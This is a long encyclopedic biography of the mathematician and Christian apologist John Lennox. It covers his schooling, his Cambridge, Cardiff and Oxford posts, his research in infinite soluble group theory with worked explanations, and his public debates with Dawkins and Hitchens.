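# John Lennox: mathematician, Christian apologist and writer on artificial intelligence

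## Education and posts, from Armagh to Oxford

John Carson Lennox (born 7 November 1943) is a Northern Irish mathematician and Christian apologist. He spent most of his career at Cardiff, working on group theory, the study of algebraic structures used to describe symmetry. He then moved to Oxford, where he is now an emeritus professor. He became famous after 2007 by debating leading atheists in public. Since 2020 he has written and spoken widely about artificial intelligence.

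Apologetics is the reasoned defence of religious belief, in Lennox's case Christianity. He made his name using it to oppose New Atheism, the movement of the mid-2000s, led by writers such as Richard Dawkins and Christopher Hitchens, that attacked religion as false and harmful. Lennox dislikes the word "apologetics". In The Singju Post's *Why I Believe In God*, the transcript of an interview with the theologian Amy Orr-Ewing, he called it "a disaster" because the Greek *apologia* means a defence, but English speakers hear an apology.

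Lennox's academic career was in mathematics, and his seventy or so papers are in algebra, but he reaches a large public on AI. The Times printed an article in which he compared forecasts of AI domination with biblical prophecy, as Evangelicals Now reported in *AI ‘scarily parallels Biblical prophecy’* (2025). On 4 June 2026 he was the guest on The Diary of a CEO, Steven Bartlett's interview podcast, and Church Times' *Quotes of the week* (2026) quoted his remark there that "Machines do not think". The publicity for the episode, The Diary Of CEO's *Christian Apologist* (2026), introduced him as an Oxford mathematician with "3 doctorates". His debates explain part of this following, and his credentials explain another part.

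Nearly every detail of Lennox's youth and travels comes from Lennox himself. The fullest account is his autobiography, *My Story* (SPCK Publishing, 2026), which is about 500 pages long. In a review titled *A life well lived*, Roques (2026) quotes Lennox's admission that he refused for many years to write the book, and points out that any autobiography depends on personal anecdote and recollection.

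### Armagh

Sources disagree on Lennox's birthplace. Entity Facts' *John Lennox*, which copies the open database Wikidata, gives Armagh, while Barnes & Noble's page for his autobiography, *My Story*, refers to "humble beginnings in Belfast". Belfast is more likely. The fuller biographies say he was born there and brought up in Armagh, which would explain how Armagh came to be listed as his birthplace.

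His father, Jack, ran a family department store in Armagh with thirty to forty employees, and his mother, Florrie, taught typing. John, the eldest of four sons, went to the Royal School, Armagh. In C.S. Lewis Institute's *Nuggets of Wisdom*, an interview from May 2019, he recalled that his father hired Protestants and Catholics as equally as he could, at a time when this was dangerous. Bombers attacked the store, and flying glass nearly killed one of the brothers. Lennox recounts in OCCA's *How John Lennox's Faith Was Shaped* that he once asked his father why he took the risk. His father said he intended to treat people of every belief as made in God's image. Lennox still bases human worth on the teaching of Genesis 1 that humans alone bear God's likeness.

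Lennox's father also gave him the Communist Manifesto, without having read it himself, because he thought his son needed to know what other people believed. Lennox tells this story often, giving his age as thirteen in the 2019 interview, about fourteen when speaking to Orr-Ewing, and mid-teens in the OCCA version. The difference is unimportant, but it gives a fair idea of how exact his recollections are.

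Lennox planned to study electronics before he turned to mathematics. He had become a licensed radio amateur, built his own transmitter and won a scholarship to study electronics at Queen's University Belfast. His headmaster, who had studied at Cambridge, then asked whether he would like to try for Cambridge. Nobody at the school could teach physics and chemistry to the necessary level, but the headmaster could teach him mathematics himself. David Gooding, a classicist at Queen's who became his mentor in reading the Bible, urged Lennox's father to let him go.

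### Cambridge

Lennox entered Emmanuel College in 1962 with two exhibitions (minor scholarships). That autumn C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer who was then Cambridge's professor of medieval and Renaissance English, gave some of his last lectures, a course on the poet John Donne. Lennox had read most of Lewis's books at home, and the lecture room was across the road from the mathematicians, so he skipped some of his own classes to go. Lennox told the C.S. Lewis Institute that Lewis started talking as he came through the door, took off his hat, scarf and coat on the way to the lectern, and put them on again at the end while still talking, finishing as he left the room.

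Lennox often tells another Cambridge story in his talks. At a college dinner he asked a Nobel laureate whether his work had ever led him to think of a mind behind the universe. Afterwards the laureate summoned him to his rooms and, in front of several senior members of the university, told him to give up his faith if he wanted a career in science. Lennox asked what he could offer that was better. The laureate suggested the philosophy of Henri Bergson, who had explained evolution by a vital impulse. Lennox said he would keep what he had, and walked out. He does not name the laureate in the version The Singju Post transcribed, and the story rests on his word. He says the encounter "put steel" into him and later took away any fear of opponents like Dawkins.

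He took his BA in 1965 and stayed for Part III, the advanced fourth year of the Cambridge mathematics course, where his results earned him a scholarship from Emmanuel. His first doctoral supervisor was Philip Hall, one of the leading group theorists of the century. James Roseblade took over after Hall retired from teaching. The thesis was called *Centrality and Permutability in Soluble Groups*. Some records date it to 1969, and others date the doctorate to 1970. Both can be right, since candidates often submit a thesis one year and take the degree the next, but the published biographies do not settle it.

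### Cardiff and Germany

After his doctorate, Lennox moved to Cardiff, then a college of the federal University of Wales. Monergism's *John Lennox*, an older biography on a theological website, says he spent 29 years there, while Trinity Forum, an American Christian organisation of which he is a senior fellow, says 26. He also spent a year each at the universities of Würzburg, Freiburg and Vienna during those years, which may explain the difference.

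Accounts also differ on his rank at Cardiff, but he was almost certainly a reader, a senior research rank just below professor in the British system. Monergism's biography gives that rank, and Lennox was still using the title on a book jacket after he reached Oxford. John Anderson, a former deputy prime minister of Australia, introduced him in a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post as having been "for years a Professor of Mathematics" there, but a host's spoken introduction is weak evidence against a written biography.

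Lennox spent two of his years abroad, at Würzburg in 1975–76 and Freiburg in 1979–80, on fellowships from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which funds foreign scholars' research in Germany. He made a point of learning German during the first fellowship. He also speaks Russian, French and Spanish, and has translated Russian mathematics.

### Communist Europe and Russia

In Berlin, Lennox met some Hungarian Christians who invited him to Budapest, he said in the interview that Spencer published as *The Exciting Christian Life of John C. Lennox*. From 1976 until the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, he went many times to Hungary, Poland and East Germany to teach the Bible to Christians. The trips had little to do with mathematics. Many older people in the region knew German and very few knew English, so he preached in German, and his Hungarian hosts interpreted. He travelled alone. He told Spencer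 that he had not been frightened, but a few years earlier he had told Orr-Ewing that he was "a bit scared" before the first trip.

East Germany made the deepest impression on Lennox. He describes visiting an evangelist whose daughter, Esther, came home from school in tears. She had always been the top pupil, but her teacher had just told her that her education was over because she would not swear allegiance to the atheist state. The oath was part of a ceremony the state had set up for adolescents to rival church confirmation. This is Lennox's account of one family, but the East German authorities are known to have kept many Christian pupils out of higher schooling. He takes it as a lesson in what happens "when atheism becomes essentially a state religion". He had been seeing official atheism first-hand for more than a decade by the time he met the New Atheists.

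After 1989 he began to visit Russia, now as a mathematician, through the Academy of Sciences. He says his hosts were polite about his algebra but mainly wanted to ask why a Western academic believed in God. At the rector's invitation he gave what he calls the first lecture on Christianity at the University of Novosibirsk in 75 years. The university opened only in 1959, so he must be counting from the Revolution of 1917.

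### The move to Oxford

Lennox became a fellow in mathematics and the philosophy of science at Green College, Oxford, a graduate college that merged with Templeton College in 2008 to form Green Templeton. The college's biography and the others in circulation don't give a date for the move. Counting 29 years from a doctorate in 1970 gives 1999, and counting 26 gives 1996. Oxford gave him its degrees in 2000, a formality that usually accompanies joining the university, so the late 1990s is a safe estimate and 1999 a reasonable guess.

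Lennox was a reader at Oxford before he became a professor. The jacket of his book *God's Undertaker*, reproduced in HyperPhysics' *John C. Lennox*, calls him "Reader in Mathematics at the University of Oxford" and a fellow of Green College. He became a professor in the summer of 2008, when the Oxford Mathematical Institute congratulated him and two colleagues, Michael Collins and John Ockendon, on "the conferment of the title of Professor of Mathematics". Oxford DPIR's *University Recognition of Distinction Exercise 2007-2008* (2008) lists the politics department's successes in the same round.

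Oxford has few established chairs, which are funded posts, so in the mid-1990s it began to confer titles on academics it already employed, with no change in their pay or duties. The title of professor was for people whose research was "of outstanding quality" and had brought them a significant international reputation. Lennox was 64 when he received it, nine months after his first debate with Dawkins. He was therefore properly a professor of mathematics at Oxford, on the university's judgement of his research, but he never held one of its chairs. The Daily Telegraph called him "Oxford's top maths professor" in a headline in June 2026, although he had long retired and nobody ranks the professors.

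Green Templeton College's *Professor John Lennox* now lists him as an emeritus fellow and the college's pastoral adviser. He also taught a module on leadership and the humanities at the university's business school from 2007 to 2018, according to Saïd Business School's *John Lennox*. He would give executives a text, often by Plato, and question them about it in the manner of Socrates.

### Bioethics and the Oxford Centre for Christian Apologetics

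In 2005, aged 61, Lennox completed an MA in bioethics with distinction. In St Mary's University's *JC Lennox*, he says he took the course to equip himself for the debate about the status and moral value of human life. He recommends it there as a course he took at St Mary's, a Catholic institution in Twickenham, although his degree is from the University of Surrey. These are very probably the same course, because St Mary's was then a college of the University of Surrey, which awarded its degrees. The MA is his only degree outside mathematics and the one most directly relevant to his later writing about technology.

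The Oxford Centre for Christian Apologetics (OCCA) opened in 2004 to train Christian speakers to answer objections to the faith. About 350 people had taken its one-year programme by 2021. Lennox taught there as an adjunct lecturer and is now its president, as OCCA's *John Lennox* records. The centre is a charity and, despite its name, is not part of the University of Oxford.

### The degrees

| Year | Degree | University | How he obtained it |
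|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | BA | Cambridge | Undergraduate course |
| 1968 | MA | Cambridge | Follows the BA after some years, without further study |
| 1970 | PhD | Cambridge | Thesis |
| 1993 | DSc | Wales (Cardiff) | Published research |
| 2000 | MA, DPhil | Oxford | Incorporation |
| 2005 | MA in bioethics | Surrey | Taught course |
| 2011 | MMath | Cambridge | Probably a late award for Part III, taken in 1966 |

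People can mistake Lennox's Oxford DPhil, the university's equivalent of a PhD, for a second research doctorate. Oxford awarded it by incorporation, which gives the holder of a Cambridge degree the equivalent Oxford degree without a new thesis or examination, so his PhD and DPhil represent the same work. OCCA and the World Science Festival, which had him on its programme in June 2026, both include the words "by incorporation". University of Waterloo's *2015-2016 John Lennox* lists the DPhil without them, and SPCK Publishing refers to his "studying at Oxford and Cambridge", although he was a research student only at Cambridge. When Lennox introduced himself in Lanier Theological Library's 2023 podcast *AI and the Future of Humanity*, he mentioned his emeritus posts and a research fellowship at the library, but neither doctorate.

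The DSc is a higher doctorate, which British universities award to established researchers for a substantial body of published work. Lennox received it more than twenty years after his thesis, and of his three doctorates it is the best evidence of his achievements as a mathematician.

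## Research in group theory

Lennox received the DSc for research on groups, most of them infinite. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements to give an element of the set. The rule must be associative, so that (ab)c equals a(bc). One element, the identity, must leave every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The whole numbers, including negative ones, form a group under addition. The 24 ways of rearranging four objects form another, the symmetric group S4, where combining two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other. Two elements commute if ab equals ba, and a group is abelian if all its elements commute with each other, which is not the case in S4.

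### Soluble, subnormal and nilpotent groups

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. It splits the group into blocks of equal size, called cosets, and the number of cosets is its index. A subgroup is normal if g⁻¹hg is in the subgroup for every h in the subgroup and every g in the group. The cosets of a normal subgroup form a group, called the quotient.

A group is soluble if it has a finite chain of subgroups, running from the identity up to the whole group, in which each subgroup is normal in the next and every quotient is abelian. In S4, the chain runs from the identity to the Klein four-group, which consists of the identity and the double swaps (12)(34), (13)(24) and (14)(23), then to the group of twelve even rearrangements, and then to S4 itself. The quotients have 4, 3 and 2 elements, and all are abelian. The symmetric group on five objects has no such chain, which is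 why no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. The word "soluble" comes from that problem.

A subnormal subgroup is one joined to the whole group by a finite chain of subgroups, each normal in the next. For example, the subgroup of S4 containing only the identity and (12)(34) is normal in the Klein four-group because that group is abelian. The Klein four-group is in turn normal in S4. But the smaller subgroup is not normal in S4, because swapping the labels 2 and 3 turns (12)(34) into (13)(24), which is not in the subgroup. Its defect, the number of steps in the shortest such chain, is 2.

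Lennox's best-known theorem also requires the idea of a nilpotent group. The centre of a group consists of the elements that commute with every element. Factoring out the centre, taking the centre of the quotient, and repeating the process produces the upper central series. A group is nilpotent if this series reaches the whole group after finitely many steps, and the number of steps is its class. Abelian groups have class 1, and every nilpotent group is soluble. S4 is soluble but not nilpotent, since its centre contains only the identity and so the series never grows.

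In a nilpotent group of class c, every subgroup is subnormal with defect at most c. James Roseblade, who supervised the later part of Lennox's doctorate, proved a converse, that a group is nilpotent if all its subgroups are subnormal and a single bound applies to their defects (Porto, Lima and Silva, 2026, *Profinite groups whose closed subgroups are subnormal of defect at most two*). The bound is necessary, since Heineken and Mohamed constructed a group with trivial centre in which every subgroup is subnormal.

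### Erdős's question

In early 1975, at a summer research institute in Sydney, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether a group with no infinite set of pairwise non-commuting elements must have a finite limit on the size of such sets. Neumann (1976), in *A problem of Paul Erdos on groups*, showed that it must. He also proved that every infinite subset of an infinite group contains two distinct commuting elements exactly when the group's centre has finite index. He later learned that Ralph McKenzie had found the same results a few months before him.

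One direction is easy to prove. If the centre has index n, then two of any n + 1 elements must lie in the same coset of the centre. They have the form gz and gw, with z and w in the centre. Since z and w commute with everything, (gz)(gw) and (gw)(gz) both equal ggzw, so the two elements commute.

An infinite example is Q8 × Z, whose elements pair an element of the quaternion group Q8 with an integer. Q8 has eight elements, ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, with ij = k but ji = −k. Its centre is ±1, so the centre of Q8 × Z consists of the pairs whose first entry is 1 or −1, and this centre has index 4. Any five elements therefore include two that commute. Neumann noticed that this number can be reduced by one, because an element of the centre commutes with everything. Four elements are therefore enough here, but three are not, since no two of (i, 0), (j, 0) and (k, 0) commute.

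The other direction takes more work. Neumann first supposed that some element g has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements of the form t⁻¹gt. By Ramsey's theorem, any infinite set of elements t that give different conjugates contains either an infinite subset with no commuting pair, which is what the proof needs, or an infinite subset whose members all commute. In the second case, multiplying each member by g produces the required set, because gu and gv commute only if u and v give the same conjugate of g. The remaining case is a group in which every element has finitely many conjugates but the centre has infinite index. For any finite list of elements in such a group, the elements that commute with all of them form a non-abelian subgroup, and Neumann used this to build the set one element at a time.

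### The Lennox–Wiegold theorem

Two elements of a group commute exactly when the subgroup they generate, which consists of all products of the two and their inverses, is abelian. Lennox and his Cardiff colleague James Wiegold asked what happens if the pair only has to generate a subgroup of some wider type. They restricted the question to soluble groups that are finitely generated, meaning that a finite list of elements produces all the others.

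Longobardi and Maj state their theorem for nilpotent subgroups in *Groups satisfying conditions on 2-generator subgroups*. If G is a finitely generated soluble group, then every infinite subset of G contains two different elements that generate a nilpotent subgroup if and only if G is finite-by-nilpotent, meaning that it has a finite normal subgroup whose quotient is nilpotent. Tomkinson (1992), in *Hypercentre-by-finite groups*, gives the equivalent condition that some term of the upper central series has finite index. Neumann's theorem has the same condition for the first term, the centre.

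The coset argument proves the easy direction. Two elements x and xz in the same coset generate the same subgroup as x and z, and this subgroup is nilpotent if z belongs to a term of the upper central series.

The condition fails for the group of symmetries of the whole numbers on a line. This group is finitely generated and soluble, and it consists of the translations and the reflections that send x to n − x, one for each whole number n. Carrying out two different reflections in turn gives a translation, so together they generate an infinite group. That group has a trivial centre, so it is not nilpotent. The reflections are therefore an infinite set in which no two elements generate a nilpotent group, and by the theorem the whole symmetry group is not finite-by-nilpotent.

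The theorem requires both solubility and finite generation. Longobardi and Maj cite an unpublished construction by M. F. Newman of an infinite, insoluble group with three generators in which any two elements generate a finite nilpotent subgroup. Because this group is finitely generated and all its elements have finite order, it would be finite if it were finite-by-nilpotent. Rotations of a circle through fractions of a turn with denominators 2, 4, 8 and so on, together with the reflections, form a soluble group that is not finitely generated. Any two of its elements generate a nilpotent subgroup, but the group is not finite-by-nilpotent.

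The abstract of the original paper, Lennox and Wiegold's *Extensions of a problem of Paul Erdös on groups* (1981), gives two other results as the main ones. A finitely generated soluble group is polycyclic if and only if every infinite set of its elements contains a pair generating a polycyclic subgroup. The same statement holds with "coherent" in place of "polycyclic" throughout, where a coherent group is one in which every finitely generated subgroup can be defined by finitely many equations. A polycyclic group is a soluble group whose chain can be chosen so that every quotient is cyclic, meaning generated by one element. According to *The Edmonton Notes on Nilpotent Groups* (2025), a new edition of lectures by Lennox's first supervisor, Philip Hall, polycyclic groups are exactly the soluble groups in which every subgroup is finitely generated.

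Lennox had proved a weaker version in 1973, requiring every pair of elements to generate a polycyclic subgroup. That version follows easily from a criterion in *A note on meta and para-Nil-Hamiltonian groups* (2024). A finitely generated soluble group is polycyclic exactly when, for any x and g, the conjugates of x by powers of g generate a finitely generated subgroup. These conjugates all lie in the subgroup that x and g generate. If that subgroup is polycyclic, all its subgroups are finitely generated, so the criterion holds. The 1981 result requires only one such pair in each infinite set of elements.

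The paper also contains a conjecture about supersoluble groups, which are polycyclic groups whose chain consists of subgroups normal in the whole group. Groves (1983) proved the conjecture, which states that a finitely generated soluble group is finite-by-supersoluble if every infinite subset of it contains a pair of elements that generates a supersoluble subgroup.

### Work with Roseblade

Lennox wrote his thesis on centrality and permutability and continued to work on both. His work on centrality led to a long paper with Roseblade in 1970, *Centrality in finitely generated soluble groups*. An element of a group may commute with a power of another element g without commuting with g itself, and different elements may need different powers. Lennox and Roseblade proved that one exponent is enough for the whole group if the group is finitely generated and abelian-by-nilpotent, meaning that it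 has an abelian normal subgroup with a nilpotent quotient. Such a group has a positive integer d such that, for every g, any element that commutes with some positive power of g also commutes with g to the power d. In the group of translations and reflections, d can be 2, because the square of a reflection is the identity and an element that commutes with a positive power of a non-trivial translation already commutes with the translation.

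*Soluble groups with many 2-generator torsion-by-nilpotent subgroups* (Trabelsi, 2005) uses this theorem to extend Lennox's work with Wiegold. It replaces "nilpotent" with "torsion-by-nilpotent", which means that the group has a normal subgroup, possibly infinite, whose elements all have finite order and whose quotient is nilpotent. One step of the proof uses the number d to make uniform the exponents that vary from element to element.

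The second joint paper, *Soluble products of polycyclic groups* (Lennox and Roseblade, 1980), considers a group in which every element is a product ab, with a from one subgroup and b from another. It shows that if both subgroups are polycyclic and the whole group is soluble, then the whole group is polycyclic. Solubility has to be assumed because a product of two soluble subgroups need not be soluble. For example, the group of 60 even rearrangements of five objects is not soluble, although it is a product of soluble subgroups with 12 and 5 elements.

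Lennox proved in *On the solubility of a product of permutable subgroups* that a product of two soluble permutable subgroups is soluble if their intersection is subnormal in both. A subgroup H is permutable if HX equals XH for every subgroup X, which is a weaker condition than being normal.

### The two monographs

Lennox wrote both his research monographs with co-authors. *Subnormal Subgroups of Groups* (1987), with Stewart Stonehewer, covers the theory of subnormal subgroups, which Helmut Wielandt began for finite groups. One of the main problems in the theory is whether two subnormal subgroups always generate a subnormal subgroup. Wielandt proved that they do in finite groups. This can fail in infinite groups, and much of the later work concerns conditions under which it holds.

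Lennox wrote *The Theory of Infinite Soluble Groups* (2004), a reference work for specialists, with Derek Robinson. It covers finitely generated soluble groups, groups of finite rank (those in which some fixed number of generators is enough for every finitely generated subgroup), cohomological methods and algorithmic problems. Papers that cite it include *Finitely generated soluble groups and their subgroups* (2010).

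### His standing as a mathematician

Lennox was a respected specialist whose theorems other specialists used and extended, but he did not change mathematics outside his field. Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations* lists 20 works from 1983 to 2010 that cite the 1981 paper. The true number is higher, since the list omits the 1992 paper by Tomkinson and the 2005 paper by Trabelsi. That is a good number for a five-page paper on infinite soluble groups, though small by the standards of mathematics as a whole. Follow-up work came from Melbourne, Glasgow, Salerno and Sétif in Algeria.

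Some of these successors sharpened the theorem. Tomkinson considered groups in which any n + 1 elements include a pair generating a nilpotent subgroup. If such a group is finitely generated and soluble, some term of its upper central series has index at most n raised to the power n⁴. For n = 3, this bound is a 39-digit number, and Tomkinson thought it was probably far from the best possible.

The subject is still active. *Neighborhoods, connectivity, and diameter of the nilpotent graph of a finite group* (2025) examines the shape of a graph that joins two elements of a group when they generate a nilpotent subgroup, the relation that Lennox and Wiegold studied. The index of a group's centre can grow exponentially with the size of the largest set of elements in which no two commute, although Neumann had guessed, "based on no evidence", that it grows no faster than the square of that size. In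 *Abelian covers and the index of the centre in a group*, Lecomte (2026) worked out the maximum number of abelian subgroups needed to cover a group whose largest non-commuting set has a given size. If that set has 21 elements, at most 1,025 abelian subgroups are needed, and the index of the centre can reach 1,048,576. Trabelsi's proof is better evidence of Lennox's own influence than these papers are, because it depends on one of his theorems.

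None of Lennox's research concerned computing or AI. The algorithmic problems in the 2004 monograph come closest, but they belong to pure mathematics. One is whether any procedure could decide if two expressions stand for the same element of a group. In *On products of subgroups in polycyclic groups*, Wilson and Lennox (1980) proved a result that later authors cited in work on a similar question, the membership problem, which is to decide whether a given element belongs to a given subgroup.

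## Debates with Dawkins, Hitchens and Singer

Lennox was 63 and little known outside mathematics and the churches when he first debated Richard Dawkins, the Oxford biologist who wrote *The God Delusion* (2006). He says he did not seek out such opponents. In CBC's *Communicating Truth in an Age of AI and Deception*, an interview for a 2026 conference of Christian broadcasters, he credited the debates to "a young American" who wanted new ways to engage secular people in Alabama.

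The American was Larry Taunton, who ran the Fixed Point Foundation, a tiny Christian organisation in Birmingham, Alabama. His account agrees with Lennox's. In July 2005 Taunton went to a conference in Oxford to recruit the theologian Alister McGrath for a debate on intelligent design, the claim that nature shows evidence of a designer. McGrath's lectures disappointed him, but one evening he heard Lennox speak to about twenty people in a small room and offered him the debate instead. Lennox replied, "I don't do debates", but he took part in it at Samford University in Birmingham in 2006.

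In March 2007 Taunton heard Dawkins and McGrath discuss their books in Oxford, and invited Dawkins to Alabama. According to Taunton, Dawkins would not cross the Atlantic to debate McGrath, and when Taunton suggested Lennox, Dawkins asked, "Who is that?" Dawkins accepted before Lennox knew about the proposed debate. Lennox protested that he was not really a debater and asked for time to think and pray.

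Later biographies disagree about some of the dates and places of the debates that followed, but reports from the time settle most of them.

| Date | Opponent | Place | Subject | Audience vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2007 | Dawkins | Alys Stephens Center, Birmingham, Alabama | *The God Delusion* | None |
| 9 August 2008 | Hitchens | Usher Hall, Edinburgh | "The New Europe should prefer the New Atheism" | Motion lost |
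| 21 October 2008 | Dawkins | Museum of Natural History, Oxford | "Has Science Buried God?" | None known |
| 3 March 2009 | Hitchens | Samford University, Birmingham, Alabama | "Is God Great?" | None known |
| 20 July 2011 | Singer | Town Hall, Melbourne | "Is There a God?" | None known |

### Dawkins in Alabama

The first Dawkins debate took place at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, in a theatre with 1,250 seats, though some accounts put it at Samford, probably by confusion with the events of 2006 and 2009. The manager had advised Taunton that a classroom would do. With no money for advertising, Taunton emailed dozens of newspaper tip lines and reached the Wall Street Journal's editorial desk by phoning its advertising department. In *Richard Dawkins John Lennox Setting the Stage*, Taunton (2019) recalls that the BBC, NPR and The Times followed once the Journal had agreed to come,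 and that the tickets sold out within hours. *The God Delusion Debate with Richard Dawkins*, on Lennox's website, puts the broadcast audience at more than a million.

The moderator, the federal judge William Pryor, took six theses from Dawkins's book, among them that faith is blind and that no one needs God to be moral. He read out a passage on each, Dawkins expanded on it for about five minutes, and Lennox replied. Dawkins gave the final closing remarks, but he later complained that Lennox had the last word on every question. The transcript on The Singju Post largely supports his complaint, as Dawkins kept using his time on one thesis to answer what Lennox had said about the previous one. The Christian Post's *Darwin's 'Rottweiler', Christian Apologist Heat Up God Debate* also noted that he had little chance for rebuttal.

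The sharpest exchange was about violence. In his book, Dawkins asks readers to imagine, with John Lennon, a world without religion and so without crusades or suicide bombers. Lennox asked the audience to imagine "with John Lennox" a world without Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot. Dawkins accepted that atheism might have been integral to their Marxism, but he saw no logical path from atheism to murder. He said that a person who believes God commands a killing can reason his way to it. Lennox answered that the same is true of any fanatical ideology, religious or not.

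Dawkins is right that disbelief in God does not by itself require anyone to do anything. But Lennox was talking about governments that had made atheism part of their programme and demolished churches in its name, and he had spent years visiting countries under such governments. His point is a good answer to the claim that the world would be safer without religion, but it has no bearing on whether God exists.

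Lennox closed with the resurrection of Jesus, which he called the central evidence for his faith. Dawkins found this disappointing after the talk of physics, saying, "It's so petty, it's so trivial". *Lennox Dawkins Debate in Birmingham AL* (2007) quotes Greg Garrison of The Birmingham News, who described the evening as "a lively joust" in which each man at times put the other on the defensive.

Taunton, who organised the event and is a close friend of Lennox, thought that Lennox had won easily, but the transcript reads as a much more even contest. According to Taunton (2019), Lennox had read *The God Delusion* twelve times, while Dawkins asked for a copy of Lennox's book only the night before. The next morning, Taunton writes, Dawkins's assistant suggested that Lennox was "just another flea", Dawkins's word for authors who live off his fame, and Dawkins snapped, "This is no flea!" Taunton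 also reports that during the debate the television crew put a cartoon of a roasted chicken over Dawkins's face on their monitors for amusement. The debate made Lennox famous and led to the later debates. He says it gave him "a worldwide platform".

### Dawkins in Oxford

The two men met again in April 2008 at Trinity College, Oxford, for a recorded conversation without an audience. In October they debated at the university's natural history museum, where Thomas Huxley and Bishop Samuel Wilberforce had argued about evolution in 1860.

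The blogger crabsallover (2009), in *John Lennox debates Richard Dawkins*, reposted a note in which Dawkins gave his view of all three meetings. Dawkins was most struck to learn at Trinity that an Oxford don believed in every miracle of the New Testament, including the turning of water into wine. He opened the museum debate by contrasting such beliefs with deism, belief in a God who sets the universe going and does not intervene. He said one could make a serious case for deism, although he would not accept it.

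A few days later, in a speech in Inverness, Lennox said that this had left him "completely stunned". Dawkins was astonished in turn, and referred to "my alleged concession to deism". He had conceded little, since he had called the case serious without accepting it. He had said something similar in Alabama, where he granted that Lennox had produced "some sort of a case" for a deistic God. Deism would also have helped Lennox little, because a deistic God never intervenes in the world and so would not have raised Jesus from the dead.

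### Hitchens in Edinburgh and Alabama

Christopher Hitchens, the journalist who wrote *God Is Not Great* (2007), was a funnier and more political opponent. He and Lennox first debated at the Edinburgh International Festival. *Is there?* (2008), which an audience member posted the next day, says that tickets cost £10 and that the organisers had to open an extra tier of seats.

Hitchens attacked religion for the harm it does. Russia had just invaded Georgia, and he spoke of "the imperialism of Russian Orthodoxy". Lennox began by saying he agreed with everything Hitchens had said, but argued that opposing religion for its evils is like opposing science because it causes pollution. He then turned to the crimes of communist states. *Is there?* notes that neither man explained how a continent could adopt atheism without forcing it on people.

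The audience voted by show of hands before and after this debate, and the two published counts differ. Jonathan Aitken, a former British cabinet minister, reported in *A Serious Encounter* (The American Spectator) that the audience of 1,400 began evenly split between supporters, opponents and undecided, and ended 55 to 40 per cent against the motion. Reimer's *Hitchens vs Lennox and Winner Was* gives 40 per cent on each side at the start and 50 to 40 per cent against at the end.

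The difference is not surprising, since nobody seems to have counted the hands exactly. In both versions the motion lost, and Lennox won over most of the people who made up their minds during the debate. Reimer adds that Hitchens conceded fairly quickly. Aitken was not neutral, since he had persuaded the festival to stage the debate and raised the money for it, but *New Europe, New Atheism* (2008), by another audience member, also records that the motion lost. The vote is weak evidence about the merits of the arguments. It is no evidence about opinion in Europe, because both Dawkins's website and Christian groups had taken an interest in the event.

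Lennox and Hitchens debated again at Samford, a Christian university, where the student Socratic Club hosted them. Hitchens opened by saying that either all religions are true, all are false, or one is true, as Collingsworth (2009) reported for the university. Lennox said that scientists cannot say what energy is, so nobody should expect him to explain the mystery of Christ's death and resurrection. The comparison is weak because physicists believe in energy on the grounds that they can measure it and predict what it will do, even though they may not know what it ultimately is.

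### Henry Ford and the engine

Lennox's favourite argument in these debates is that science and God explain different things. He was already using it in the lecture that Taunton heard in 2005, with a Ford car, a cake by an imaginary Aunt Matilda and Frank Whittle's jet engine as his examples. It is also central to *God's Undertaker* (2007), the book that Dawkins read on the morning of the first debate. With the Ford, it runs as follows:

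1. An engineer can explain completely how a Ford engine runs without mentioning Henry Ford.
2. Ford existed all the same, and without him there would have been no such engine.
3. A complete account of how something works therefore does not rule out a person who made it.
4. Physics and biology are accounts of how nature works.
5. Their success therefore does not rule out a creator.

In Alabama, Lennox called Dawkins's error "confusing mechanism with agency", and gave Newton as an example of a scientist who praised God more after finding a mechanism. Lennox also uses the analogy of a cake baked by Aunt Matilda. Chemists can analyse everything in it, but only she can tell them why she baked it. Similarly, he argues, people can learn the purpose of the universe only if its maker reveals it.

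The argument works against anyone who thinks that finding a mechanism is enough to rule out God, but it gives no reason to believe in God. We know about Ford from factories, photographs and company records, not from the engine itself. We also know from experience that people make engines, but nobody has experience of how universes are made.

The analogy also fits evolution badly. The physics of combustion explains how an engine runs, but not where it came from. Natural selection is a theory of where complex living things came from, which is the question Ford answers in the example. Dawkins made this point in his closing remarks in Alabama, saying that anyone who sees a garden will think of a gardener, but that Darwin had shown the complexity of life did not need one. Lennox can still hold that God made the laws under which evolution works, which biology cannot refute but does not support.

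Dawkins also replied that a designer needs explaining too. He argued that a God able to set the constants of physics would have to be at least as complex as the universe, so invoking him leaves more to explain. Lennox answered that the question "who created God?" applies only to created gods, and that Christians believe in an eternal one. He added that a good explanation can be more complex than the thing it explains. His example was an archaeologist who sees two scratches on a cave wall, recognises the Chinese character for a human being, and rightly infers a human mind. Dawkins agreed with that inference, but said that the human who made the scratches then needs an explanation, which evolution supplies.

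The cave example shows that we can accept an explanation before we can explain it, so the question "Who designed the designer?" does not prove that there was no designer. But Dawkins was asking how complexity could arise in the first place, and a theory that starts with an immensely capable mind does not explain that. If God is eternal, he had no beginning, but that does not explain why such a mind exists rather than nothing. Dawkins had no complete answer either. He said that cosmology was still "waiting for its Darwin", and offered many universes with different constants as an interim explanation.

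### Can an atheist trust his own mind?

Lennox also argued in Alabama that atheism undermines science. C. S. Lewis had used a similar argument, and the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga has developed it in detail. Lennox's version has these steps:

1. If atheism is true, thoughts are only the motions of atoms in brains that a mindless, unguided process produced.
2. Such a process gives us no reason to expect our thoughts to be true.
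3. An atheist therefore has no reason to trust his thoughts, atheism included.
4. Science depends on trusting human reason.
5. Atheism therefore undermines science.

Lennox compared the atheist to someone sawing off the branch he is sitting on. If one God made both the universe and the human mind, he said, it is no surprise that the mind can understand the universe. Dawkins did not reply, because the judge moved on to the next thesis.

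The best reply is that natural selection can favour reliable thinking even though nobody guides it. A monkey that misjudges the distance to the next branch falls. A person who sees three lions enter a thicket and two leave is safer if they can work out that one is still there. Animals that get such things right leave more descendants, so evolution gives us a reason to trust our minds on everyday matters.

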